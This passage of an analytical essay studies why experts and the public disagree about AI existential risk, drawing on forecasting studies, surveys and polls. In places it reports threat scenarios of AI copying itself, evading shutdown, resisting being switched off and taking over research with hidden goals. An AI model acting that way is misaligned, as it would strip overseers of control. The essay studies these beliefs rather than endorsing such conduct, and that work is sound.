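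### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

Surveys can only show which beliefs go together. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people directly how a change in one belief would affect another. It did this in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would settle the matter. The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The institute published a report in 2024, and an article followed in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

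It grew out of a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions) gave 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much, and some readers suspected that the two sides had barely engaged with each other's arguments.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the follow-up was meant to rule this out. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved the 11 concerned experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum, and met in pairs for about 35 moderated one-hour video calls, in which each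 had to summarize the other's position.

The forecasts hardly converged. The skeptics' median chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The strict definition covered only extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years. But the groups still disagreed under a looser definition. The median concerned participant gave a 32 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median skeptic gave 1 percent.

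Small changes in belief are common when opponents collaborate. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave answers like "it's complicated."

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was not the main problem, because each side could summarize the other's best arguments. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out that the skeptics' version of the concerned case left out the first argument on the concerned side's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right.

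### How to measure a crux

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them about whether an event would happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of these questions and about an hour on each of four others. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

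Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the risk if the event did not happen. This follows from the other answers, because a coherent person's present estimate is the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. In their example, Alice puts the risk at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28 percent if that happened. If it doesn't happen, her estimate must be (20 − 0.35 × 28) ÷ 0.65, or 15.7 percent.

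Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much a person could expect to learn from the answer, as a percentage of what the person would learn from being told whether the catastrophe happens. By this demanding standard, Alice's question scores only 2.08 percent, even though the answer would move her estimate to 28 or 15.7 percent, which many people would consider a real change of mind. The median score for each participant's best question was 5.3 percent in the concerned group and 9.5 percent among the skeptics.

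The table shows five of the questions. Each figure is a group median, so the figures in a row come from different people and may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned | Chance of event: skeptics | Risk if yes / no: concerned | Risk if yes / no: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
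| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5 percent or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

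The two groups shared only one top question, which was whether people they trusted had changed their minds. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know about alignment, or how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. The skeptics wanted to know whether deadlier technologies were coming and whether AI would be caught seeking power.

### How much of the gap a crux would close

The first question in the table was the best for reducing disagreement between the groups. The tester it names is METR, an organization that checks AI models for dangerous abilities. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, some version of this question would reduce disagreement more than any other question.

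Rosenberg and colleagues work through the median pair, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

They combine the two forecasts of METR's finding into a 22 percent chance and report an expected gap of 21.48 points, about 5 percent smaller than the present one. (A plain weighted average of the two gaps gives 21.7. The published figure seems to come from applying a percentage on their logarithmic measure to the gap in points.)

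By Yael's own probabilities, the answer will on average leave Yael's estimate unchanged, as it must for any coherent person. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake considers the alarming result less likely, which shifts the combined forecast toward the outcome that would reassure Yael. A question therefore scores well on this measure only if two people agree about what an event would mean but disagree about whether it will happen.

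Blake and Yael disagree mostly about the later steps of the argument. They differ by a factor of two on the probability that METR will find AI that can copy itself and evade shutdown, but by a factor of about 140 on the probability of what follows if it does.

The METR question might matter more to other skeptics. If METR found these abilities, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent, but that skeptic sees only a 1 percent chance of this finding. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't coherently expect a large increase, because even a 10 percent chance of moving to 1 percent would account for the whole estimate. So the low scores partly reflect how confident the skeptics already were and don't show that their beliefs are unconnected.

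### Do the deciding questions come too late?

Perhaps nothing that happens by 2030 can provide much evidence about 2100. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median probability was 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent in the concerned group. Disagreement about whether people will build powerful AI this century therefore explains almost none of the gap between the groups. But they differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. The skeptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

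The groups also came closer to agreement when asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When AI causes one of these disasters | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

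Rosenberg and colleagues infer that the groups expect similar amounts of trouble at different times. This is partly right, but lengthening the period and counting milder disasters have different effects. The groups' final median probabilities of existential catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of 167. Counting milder disasters by 2100 as well reduces this to a factor of less than 5, and extending the period to a thousand years reduces it to 1.3. By this measure, most of the agreement comes from counting milder disasters. In percentage points, however, counting them widens the gap from about 20 to 27, and only the longer period narrows it. The skeptics may also have had different disasters in mind. They gave a higher probability than the concerned group to a large fall in well-being through misuse of AI by 2100 (4 percent against 2), but a much lower one to AI intentionally causing extinction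 (0.02 percent against 12).

A question with a later deadline wouldn't necessarily help either. The study included one about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070. The concerned group found it more informative than any question about 2030. But ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. The concerned group split five to six. Some took explosive growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it. Learning the answer in 2070 could therefore make two people disagree more than before.

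The participants also forecast that some surprising events would change their estimates of the risk only slightly. One such event was AI solving one of the famous mathematical problems by 2030. Both groups thought this was unlikely, the concerned group more so.

Short-term forecasts also haven't shown which side to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. The experts included specialists in climate, nuclear war and pandemics, so this is only an indirect comparison of the two AI camps.

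### Different starting points

Another reading is that the groups differ about much more than AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about it usually fail. The concerned participants often started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived, and thought that past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as AI.

A participant called Teshi described the difference as "default-success" against "default-failure." The skeptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, while the concerned group did the same for the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. With five independent steps, each at even odds, the first method puts the risk of extinction at about 3 percent (0.5⁵) and the second at about 97 percent (1 − 0.5⁵). Both groups follow their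 arguments step by step and the arithmetic is sound, but they have chosen different arguments.

Even chances are a natural choice for someone who has no idea, so it matters more which list they use. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. It compares the problem to a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, and a single number doesn't show that range. Two people who know equally little about AI could therefore give very different estimates of the risk.

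Discussion won't necessarily bring such people together. Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't disagree if they start with the same prior probabilities and have common knowledge of one another's current estimates and rationality. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful. Suppose one person starts at 0.1 percent and another at 25 percent, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, they move to about 1 percent and 77 percent. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but they are now further apart in percentage points.

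This reading fits the disagreement between Blake and Yael, who would draw very different conclusions from the same discovery. But "worldview" may overstate what separates the groups. Another commenter on the summary suggested that people who predict a break with history always need a theory to explain it, while people who expect no break can point to the record. If so, the concerned participants might rely on long arguments about AI without trusting long arguments in general. To test this, researchers would have to see how the same people forecast something unrelated, such as the effects of a new medical technology.

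### Do people know their own cruxes?

Both readings take the participants' conditional forecasts at face value, and there are reasons not to. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. But when asked about particular AI policies, the concerned participants often said that adopting them would change their estimates very little. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this inconsistent. The answers may be consistent, though, because a law passed by 2030 might also be a sign that AI had become frightening, which would offset the good the law did.

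The answers to a question about "warning shots" are harder to explain by logic. The question described two disasters caused by AI, the second of which killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $10 billion of damage. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median risk if this happened was 37 percent, above their starting point of 25 percent. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17 percent. The same event had become a reason for less worry instead of more, perhaps because participants had thought about how governments would respond. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

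The study is also only a weak test of whether participants were coherent. Because Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the second conditional forecast instead of asking for it, the two forecasts were bound to average out correctly. The researchers still dropped 13 answers, about 2 percent, because they were logically impossible. But a participant could pass this check without a settled view of how the event and the risk were related.

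Stated cruxes may fail because researchers ask about the wrong ones, which would be a less damaging explanation. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) makes this argument about politics, where correcting a false belief usually changes the belief but hardly affects the attitude it seems to support. The paper proposes that the corrections address beliefs people don't much rely on, and uses language models to identify the beliefs people describe as central. In the AI study, the cruxes also had to be events that could be checked by 2030, so a skeptic whose estimate rests on the difficulty of killing people in remote places would have found few suitable questions.

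For each group, the highest-scoring question about 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly took such a change as a sign of new evidence, which would be reasonable. But the median skeptic's estimate would not change at all if leading alignment researchers halved theirs, even though those researchers would presumably have evidence too.

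## Do values or social learning explain AI risk camps?

Carlsmith's argument can explain why people's individual beliefs about AI correlate with their overall estimates of the risk, but not why people who expect AGI soon also tend to doubt that anyone could switch it off. Political researchers turned to values and social learning to explain links between beliefs that logic couldn't, and either might also explain those in AI. A general distrust of technology could make every step of the argument look more likely, or people might pick up the whole set of answers from colleagues and books.

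### Values in 24 countries

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and trust, and its latest wave also asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyzed data on 40,960 people in 24 country samples. Of the 33,803 who gave an opinion about AI, 57 percent thought it was good.

Flanders and Nungsari had a computer model predict each person's view of AI from 287 other pieces of information about them. They scored the model by how often it ranked a randomly chosen person who thinks AI is good above a randomly chosen person who thinks it is bad. Guessing would score .5, and the model scored .769. The strongest predictor was whether people thought science and technology make the world better or worse. Flanders and Nungsari also built ten separate models for each country. This question was among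 the top ten predictors in at least half of a country's models in 20 countries, compared with five countries for the next most consistent predictor.

The link between people's views of technology and their views of AI doesn't explain much, because AI is a technology, and someone who thinks technology improves the world has already partly answered the question about AI. Flanders and Nungsari reply that the two answers can differ because AI raises concerns of its own, such as surveillance and machines making decisions for people. That is true, but the result still looks a lot like the general attitude for or against AI that seemed to connect the public's answers in other surveys. The model also didn't depend heavily on the technology question, since its score fell only to .747 without it.

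Flanders and Nungsari also sorted everyone into 11 groups by their values and social position, leaving out their views on AI. The share who thought AI was good ranged only from 49.1 percent, among "religious social traditionalists", to 62.2 percent, among "secular private-choice individualists". We would expect sharper disagreement if opinions about AI belonged to a larger package of values. The differences didn't follow religion either. Three other religious groups were at about 60 percent, while a highly secular and cosmopolitan group was at 54.

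Group membership accounted for 0.70 percent of the variation in people's views of AI, equivalent to a correlation of about .08. By the product rule, even if group membership perfectly predicted another opinion, it would account for a correlation of only about .08 between that opinion and views of AI.

However, sorting people into 11 groups discards a lot of information, since two members of the same group can differ on the one value that matters for AI. The full model did much better than guessing, so people's values and circumstances do help predict what they think of AI. But the combinations of values that distinguish one kind of person from another are nearly useless for this. Flanders and Nungsari cite Converse and suggest that AI touches on science, work, surveillance and authority, but no one has yet combined these into one package of beliefs across so many countries.

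The same value could also matter more in some places than in others. In nine of the 11 groups, people more optimistic about science were clearly more likely to approve of AI, by 5 to 17 percentage points per standard deviation of optimism. Yet approval was highest, at 66 percent, in a set of four countries (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) where optimism about science was low.

The survey question is also about whether AI is good overall, not how dangerous it is. A person could expect AI to cure cancer, think there is a 5 percent chance that it kills everyone, and still answer "good".

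### Values in arguments

Values might matter more to people who argue about AI risk in public. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) studies guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews with scientists, executives and others. Its September 2026 version covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

They used language models to break each guest's argument into five kinds of premises: claims about current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions, and values. Then they paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different guest. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. For these pairs, they used the models to look for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two guests resolved all their other disagreements.

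| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the risks of AI are manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever. Both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

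The method can detect disagreements about values. In arguments about AI companions, values made up a larger share of disagreements (33.4 percent) than of premises (25.6 percent), though with so few arguments, the difference could be due to chance. For instance, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute a chatbot maker's evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness, but thought human company was better.

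An obvious objection is that people often don't state their values. Koçak and colleagues found that guests left 42.5 percent of their value premises unstated. They reply that they used models to infer what each guest must have assumed for the argument to make sense. But several assumptions may make an argument work equally well. Suppose a guest argues that AI will probably be safe and that we should therefore build it. The missing premise could be that large benefits justify a small risk of extinction, which many people would reject, or that people should generally go ahead with things that are probably safe, which sounds harmless. If the models tend to supply the harmless premise, the researchers will miss the disagreement.

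Koçak and colleagues also point out that the Forecasting Research Institute's skeptics and concerned experts talked for weeks and didn't find a moral conflict behind their dispute either. But that project asked people for probabilities. How likely a catastrophe is and whether AI is controllable are factual questions, so people will mostly argue about them using facts, forecasts and causes, whatever their values are. Values could matter more in an argument about what to do, since two people who both put the risk of extinction at 5 percent could still disagree about whether to stop developing AI.

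Values may also affect which factual claims people believe. A guest who admires inventors may be quick to accept that good AIs will protect us from bad ones, and would then give an argument that contains no controversial value. Koçak and colleagues accept that the reasoning people express may differ from the reasoning that led them to their opinion. Their results are therefore fairly good evidence that the two sides do not openly argue from different moral premises about extinction, but much weaker evidence that values had no effect on which side people took.

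### Worldviews in print

Many of the podcast guests gave the same arguments. Twelve speakers gave the pessimists' most common causal story, in which a superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for humans. Ten gave the optimists' most common one, that there is no credible path to superintelligence any time soon. This repetition fits Converse's account, in which a few people put ideas together and many others repeat them, though several people could also reach a simple argument independently.

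Three works from 2025 each present a set of connected ideas about AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are presenting a worldview rather than defending a single claim. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month story about an AI company whose systems take over its research. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

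| | *AI as Normal Technology* | *AI 2027* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast? | Decades, because organizations are slow to change how they work | Superintelligence within a few years, because AI speeds up AI research | No date |
| Can people stay in control? | Yes, with methods like those used for other technologies | Perhaps, if developers slow down in time | No |
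| Why? | Being intelligent does not by itself give a system power | Training may produce goals that developers did not intend and cannot detect | Developers grow AIs rather than design them, so they cannot choose what the AIs want |
| What should governments do? | Make society more resilient, and avoid restricting AI to a few companies | The better ending involves a slowdown and more oversight | Agree on a worldwide ban |

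The beliefs in each package support one another. If businesses and hospitals take decades to adopt AI, people will have time to notice problems and fix them, but they may not have that time if AI makes AI research much faster.

But a reader could accept some of the beliefs in these packages and reject others without contradiction. Someone might accept Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will spread slowly and still want the government to license the most powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such restrictions partly because they think restrictions would concentrate power, a concern separate from how quickly AI spreads. Someone else might accept the timeline in *AI 2027* and expect the resulting systems to follow instructions. And Yudkowsky and Soares show that a person can be certain of disaster without claiming to know when it will come, so the most pessimistic view does not require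 short timelines.

The works may matter more for their labels than their arguments. For example, O'Donovan and colleagues describe most AI researchers as seeing AI as a normal technology, based on a survey from mid-2024, before Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology". The researchers who wrote that they were worried about misinformation cannot have got that concern from the essay. But someone who now learns that they hold the "normal technology" view may also learn what people with that view are supposed to think about licensing and bans.

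### Why members of a community agree

Suppose everyone at an AI safety organization expects AGI within ten years, thinks it will be hard to control and wants governments to slow it down. They may have learned these views from each other after they joined, or applied because they already held them. Or they may all have read the same arguments and would have found them convincing wherever they worked.

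The explanations are easy to confuse. For example, the case for AI risk might persuade 100 of 1,000 readers. If 50 of those 100 join a group that works on the problem and none of the other 900 do, the group will be unanimous, even though nobody in it has influenced anybody and the arguments failed to persuade 90% of readers. All its members can truthfully say that the arguments convinced them. A visitor might wrongly conclude that the arguments are overwhelming, or that the group pressures people to conform.

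The Forecasting Research Institute's project is some evidence against the idea that shared arguments are enough. The skeptics heard the concerned side's arguments at length and barely changed their minds. But the organizers chose these people because they were skeptics, and many of them had already heard the arguments in an earlier tournament. They resemble the 900 in the example, so it's not surprising that another round didn't persuade them. The project provides little evidence about people hearing the case for the first time.

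Field's finding that people who know the research are more worried fits all three explanations. Beliefs that the arguments don't connect are more useful for distinguishing between the explanations. In Field's survey, safety researchers agreed more strongly than academics, by a full point on a five-point scale, that some AIs may have welfare we should care about. The standard arguments for catastrophe don't support this view, because a machine can be dangerous without feeling anything. Perhaps safety researchers learn it from each other, or perhaps people who worry about extinction also tend to worry about the suffering of unfamiliar beings. Either would be a reason to doubt that the arguments alone explain the beliefs safety researchers share. However, the survey included very few safety researchers.

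People can adopt a community's views because they have reason to trust it, not just to conform. A new employee who has checked her colleagues' reasoning about control and found it sound has some reason to trust them about timelines too, just as a voter can sensibly adopt a party's view of banking regulation. But if her colleagues adopted their views on timelines the same way, twenty people who agree may all be relying on one person's calculation.

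A community also affects which arguments its members hear. People who mainly meet others who share their concern will hear more and better reasons for it than they would elsewhere. They may respond sensibly to those reasons and still end up with a different view than they would have among skeptics. So even when people form their views in response to arguments, part of the explanation may be social.

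### Are American parties teaching a package?

Most people will never join an AI safety organization or read a long essay about AI, but many identify with a political party. In the 2024 data that Rafe and colleagues used, party poorly predicted how worried Americans were about AI. If parties have begun to teach their voters what to think about it, the gaps between Republicans and Democrats should have grown since then.

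Republicans had been more concerned about AI than Democrats since 2021, but that gap had closed by June 2025. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were then more concerned than excited about AI. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows that the parties switched places on trust. A gap seems to have opened during 2026 on whether AI is developing too fast. YouGov found the parties close together at the start of June, but they were 22 points apart in a September poll that Labow (2026) describes for the AP-NORC polling center in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

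| Opinion | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023: Republicans 59%, Democrats 46% | 2025: Republicans 50%, Democrats 51% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024: Republicans 70%, Democrats 54% | 2026: Republicans 61%, Democrats 74% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 2024: Republicans 60%, Democrats 59% | 2026: Republicans 53%, Democrats 65% |
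| AI is developing too fast (two pollsters) | June 2026: Republicans 66%, Democrats 71% | September 2026: Republicans 54%, Democrats 76% |

In every row, Democrats became more worried or distrustful relative to Republicans. The largest swing, 29 points, was in confidence in the government, but it is also the easiest to explain without any change in views on AI. Republicans took over the presidency between the two surveys, so a Democrat who was as worried about AI in 2026 as in 2024 could have lost confidence in the government because Donald Trump was running it. In 2025, more Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI (54 percent) than trusted the United States to do so (36 percent).

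This explains the gap on companies less well, and it hardly explains the gap on speed. The figures on speed come from different pollsters with different samples and wording, so the increase in the gap from 5 to 22 points is uncertain. But the difference in answer options probably didn't cause the increase. YouGov's results include people who weren't sure, while AP-NORC's include almost none. Pressing undecided people to choose should, if anything, have raised the share who said "too fast", but among Republicans that share was 12 points lower in AP-NORC's poll.

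Concern about AI also shifted by age. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that overall concern stayed almost flat, at 52 percent in both 2023 and 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, it rose from 39 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 56 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64. The rise among young adults is larger than either party's change on the same question between 2023 and 2025.

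### Old quarrels and new ones

The parties differ most on AI questions that involve issues they already argued about. Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted human control of AI, worker protection and innovation to be high priorities, but the parties diverged on whether the government should minimize environmental harm and compete with other countries. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that Republicans cared more about economic growth. In another poll, by Gallup, 58 percent of Democrats but only 30 percent of Republicans wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad group of allies.

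None of this requires a party to have taught its voters about AI. A Republican who has long worried about China can apply that worry to AI, just as a Democrat can apply an old concern about power plants to data centers. This would fit Vishwanath's finding that existing values help shape opinions on new issues. The two parties' voters still mostly agree on whether people will keep control of AI, which is the question with no real precedent.

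This may not last, because older political disputes affect what people are willing to do about AI risk. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether it was acceptable to slow AI development and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to want to keep the lead. People who have decided that America must not slow down have a motive to think the danger is exaggerated.

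### What party leaders have told their voters

Voters can learn a position from their party only if the party has one. On September 14, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On October 4, he set up a task force on AI (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

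A loyal supporter who listened to all of this would struggle to say whether Republicans are supposed to think AI is dangerous. The only consistent message was that America must not fall behind China, which is also one of the points where Republican and Democratic voters differ.

Other Republicans have disagreed with Trump openly. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that Florida governor Ron DeSantis opposed Trump's efforts to override state AI laws and tried to pass an AI "bill of rights", and that the administration came out against an AI safety bill by Republicans in Utah.

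Some Republican voters seem to have missed the message. On September 15 and 16, just after the "hoax" remark, the poll *Trump and AI* asked 1,007 likely voters whether Trump put innovation or safety first, which is close to a test of placement knowledge. Among Republicans, 42 percent said innovation, 28 percent said safety and 30 percent weren't sure. Since 73 percent of Republicans put safety first themselves, some of those who answered "safety" may have assumed that the president agreed with them. Democrats were about as likely to be unsure (34 percent), but 63 percent said innovation and only 3 percent said safety. In the same poll, 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of the administration's handling of AI and 42 percent had no opinion on it.

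Many Republicans did not follow the message where it was clearer. Trump's AI policy has favored building more infrastructure, yet UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that Republicans opposed a data center in their own community by 52 to 18 percent. Among the president's strongest supporters, 42 percent opposed one and 25 percent favored it. This doesn't prove that they reject the policy, because people can support data centers in general without wanting to live next to one.

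Trump signed an order in June 2026 that asked developers to voluntarily submit their models for government review. A poll that the Star-Telegram reported a few weeks later found that 64 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats supported a formal review before companies release their models.

Neither party had convinced voters that it would handle AI better. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a poll in which slightly more voters trusted the Republicans to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported the opposite. In Labow's figures, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither, which may explain why the polls disagreed.

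The party gaps have grown on trust and probably on speed, but hardly on whether safety matters. Voters following party leaders could explain part of the growth, but Republicans' concern about AI was already falling by 2025, well before the "hoax" remark, so that remark can't have started the decline. All of these polls ended before November, when Trump began to speak more favorably of guardrails. If Republicans take their views from him, their support for guardrails should have increased after that.

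### Ideology outside the United States

American parties might be unusual, since they disagree about nearly everything. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries and differed little between left and right. It was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who said they knew more about AI.

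Lundgren and Tallberg estimated the effects of ideology and perceived risk together, so this result may understate ideology's influence. If people on the left wanted more regulation only because they thought AI was more dangerous, the whole difference would appear as an effect of perceived risk, and ideology would seem to have no effect.

But they also ran an experiment that largely avoids this problem. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary regulations that differed in whether they favored safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Safety had the largest influence, making a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that favored innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg compared participants on the left and right and found that ideology did not shape these choices. That is surprising for the choice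 between governments and companies, because the left and right have argued about something close to it for a century.

One attitude did carry over from older disputes. People who generally favored international cooperation, even if it meant giving up some national sovereignty, were more likely to want international rules for AI. Like the American disagreement about allies, this connects AI to an existing issue but doesn't concern how dangerous AI is.

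In Germany, too, Cremaschi and colleagues found that voting intention barely predicted fear of uncontrollable AI. But the seven-country result doesn't rule out a growing party divide in the United States. Americans made up a seventh of the sample, so a gap that existed only among them would be a seventh as large in the average.

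## Which methods carry over to AI, and where does the comparison fail?

Existing surveys about AI were not designed to find out whether people learn their beliefs as a package or work them out for themselves. Political scientists have study designs that could help, but these rely on things that are easy to find in politics, such as parties with public positions and thousands of willing participants. AI research has only some of these.

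### A placement test for AI researchers

Freeder and colleagues asked people where they stood on several issues and where the parties or candidates stood. An AI version would first ask researchers to answer a list of questions themselves, then ask how a typical researcher who is concerned about catastrophe and a typical unconcerned researcher would answer each one. Participants would get a question right if they put these two imaginary researchers in the correct order.

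Some of the questions should cover steps in the argument for AI risk, such as whether AIs will have their own goals and whether people can switch them off. Others should have no logical link to that argument, such as whether some AIs have welfare that people ought to care about. If people learn their beliefs as a package, answers should correlate among those who know which positions each camp holds, even on the unlinked questions, because someone who copies a camp's beliefs has no reason to copy only the linked ones. If people infer their beliefs from the arguments, answers should correlate among those who understand the arguments, and only on the linked questions.

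The survey therefore also has to test whether participants understand the arguments. Field asked how well people knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", but a person can know the term without understanding the reasoning behind it. A better question would describe an AI with a harmless goal and ask for the best explanation of why it might still resist being switched off, whether or not the participant believes it would.

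The table shows where answers should correlate if one explanation were entirely right.

| What the participant knows | If people learn packages | If people infer beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Only which camp holds which position | Linked and unlinked questions | Neither |
| Only the arguments | Neither | Linked questions |
| Both | Linked and unlinked questions | Linked questions |
| Neither | Neither | Neither |

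People who know both the arguments and what each camp thinks are the hardest to interpret. Their answers to linked questions should correlate whether they inferred their views or picked them up from others. The two explanations make different predictions about unlinked questions, but a correlation there wouldn't show how someone reached her other views. A researcher may have inferred her views on goals and off switches, then picked up her view of AI welfare from colleagues. Someone who understands the arguments can also pass the placement test without having heard what either camp thinks, by working out that a person who fears AI will distrust off switches.

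Most experts probably know both the camps' positions and the arguments, or neither. Suppose that in a survey of 400 researchers, half know the positions, half know the arguments, and 80 percent of those who know one also know the other. Then 160 people know both and 160 know neither, which leaves only 40 who know just the positions and 40 who know just the arguments. In a group of 40, a correlation of .25 has a 95 percent interval from −.07 to .52, so the true correlation could easily be zero.

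One solution is to create these groups by experiment. A lecturer could teach some randomly chosen students the arguments without mentioning who accepts them, and give other students a list of what each camp believes without the reasons. If only the students with the list later gave correlated answers on unlinked questions, the arguments would be an unlikely explanation for the correlation. This would show that people can learn a package of beliefs from labels, though not that today's researchers did.

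The test also needs an answer key, and there is no published platform for "a typical concerned researcher" as there is for a political party. The organizers could split participants by overall risk estimate, say above 10 percent and below 1 percent, and use each group's median answer as the key. If the two medians are nearly the same, the question has no right answer, and the organizers should drop it from the test of placement knowledge.

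### What researchers have already asked

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) came fairly close to a placement test. It surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's chatbots. Participants said whether they agreed with statements about AGI, catastrophe and unrelated matters such as anonymous peer review, then predicted what share of the field would agree.

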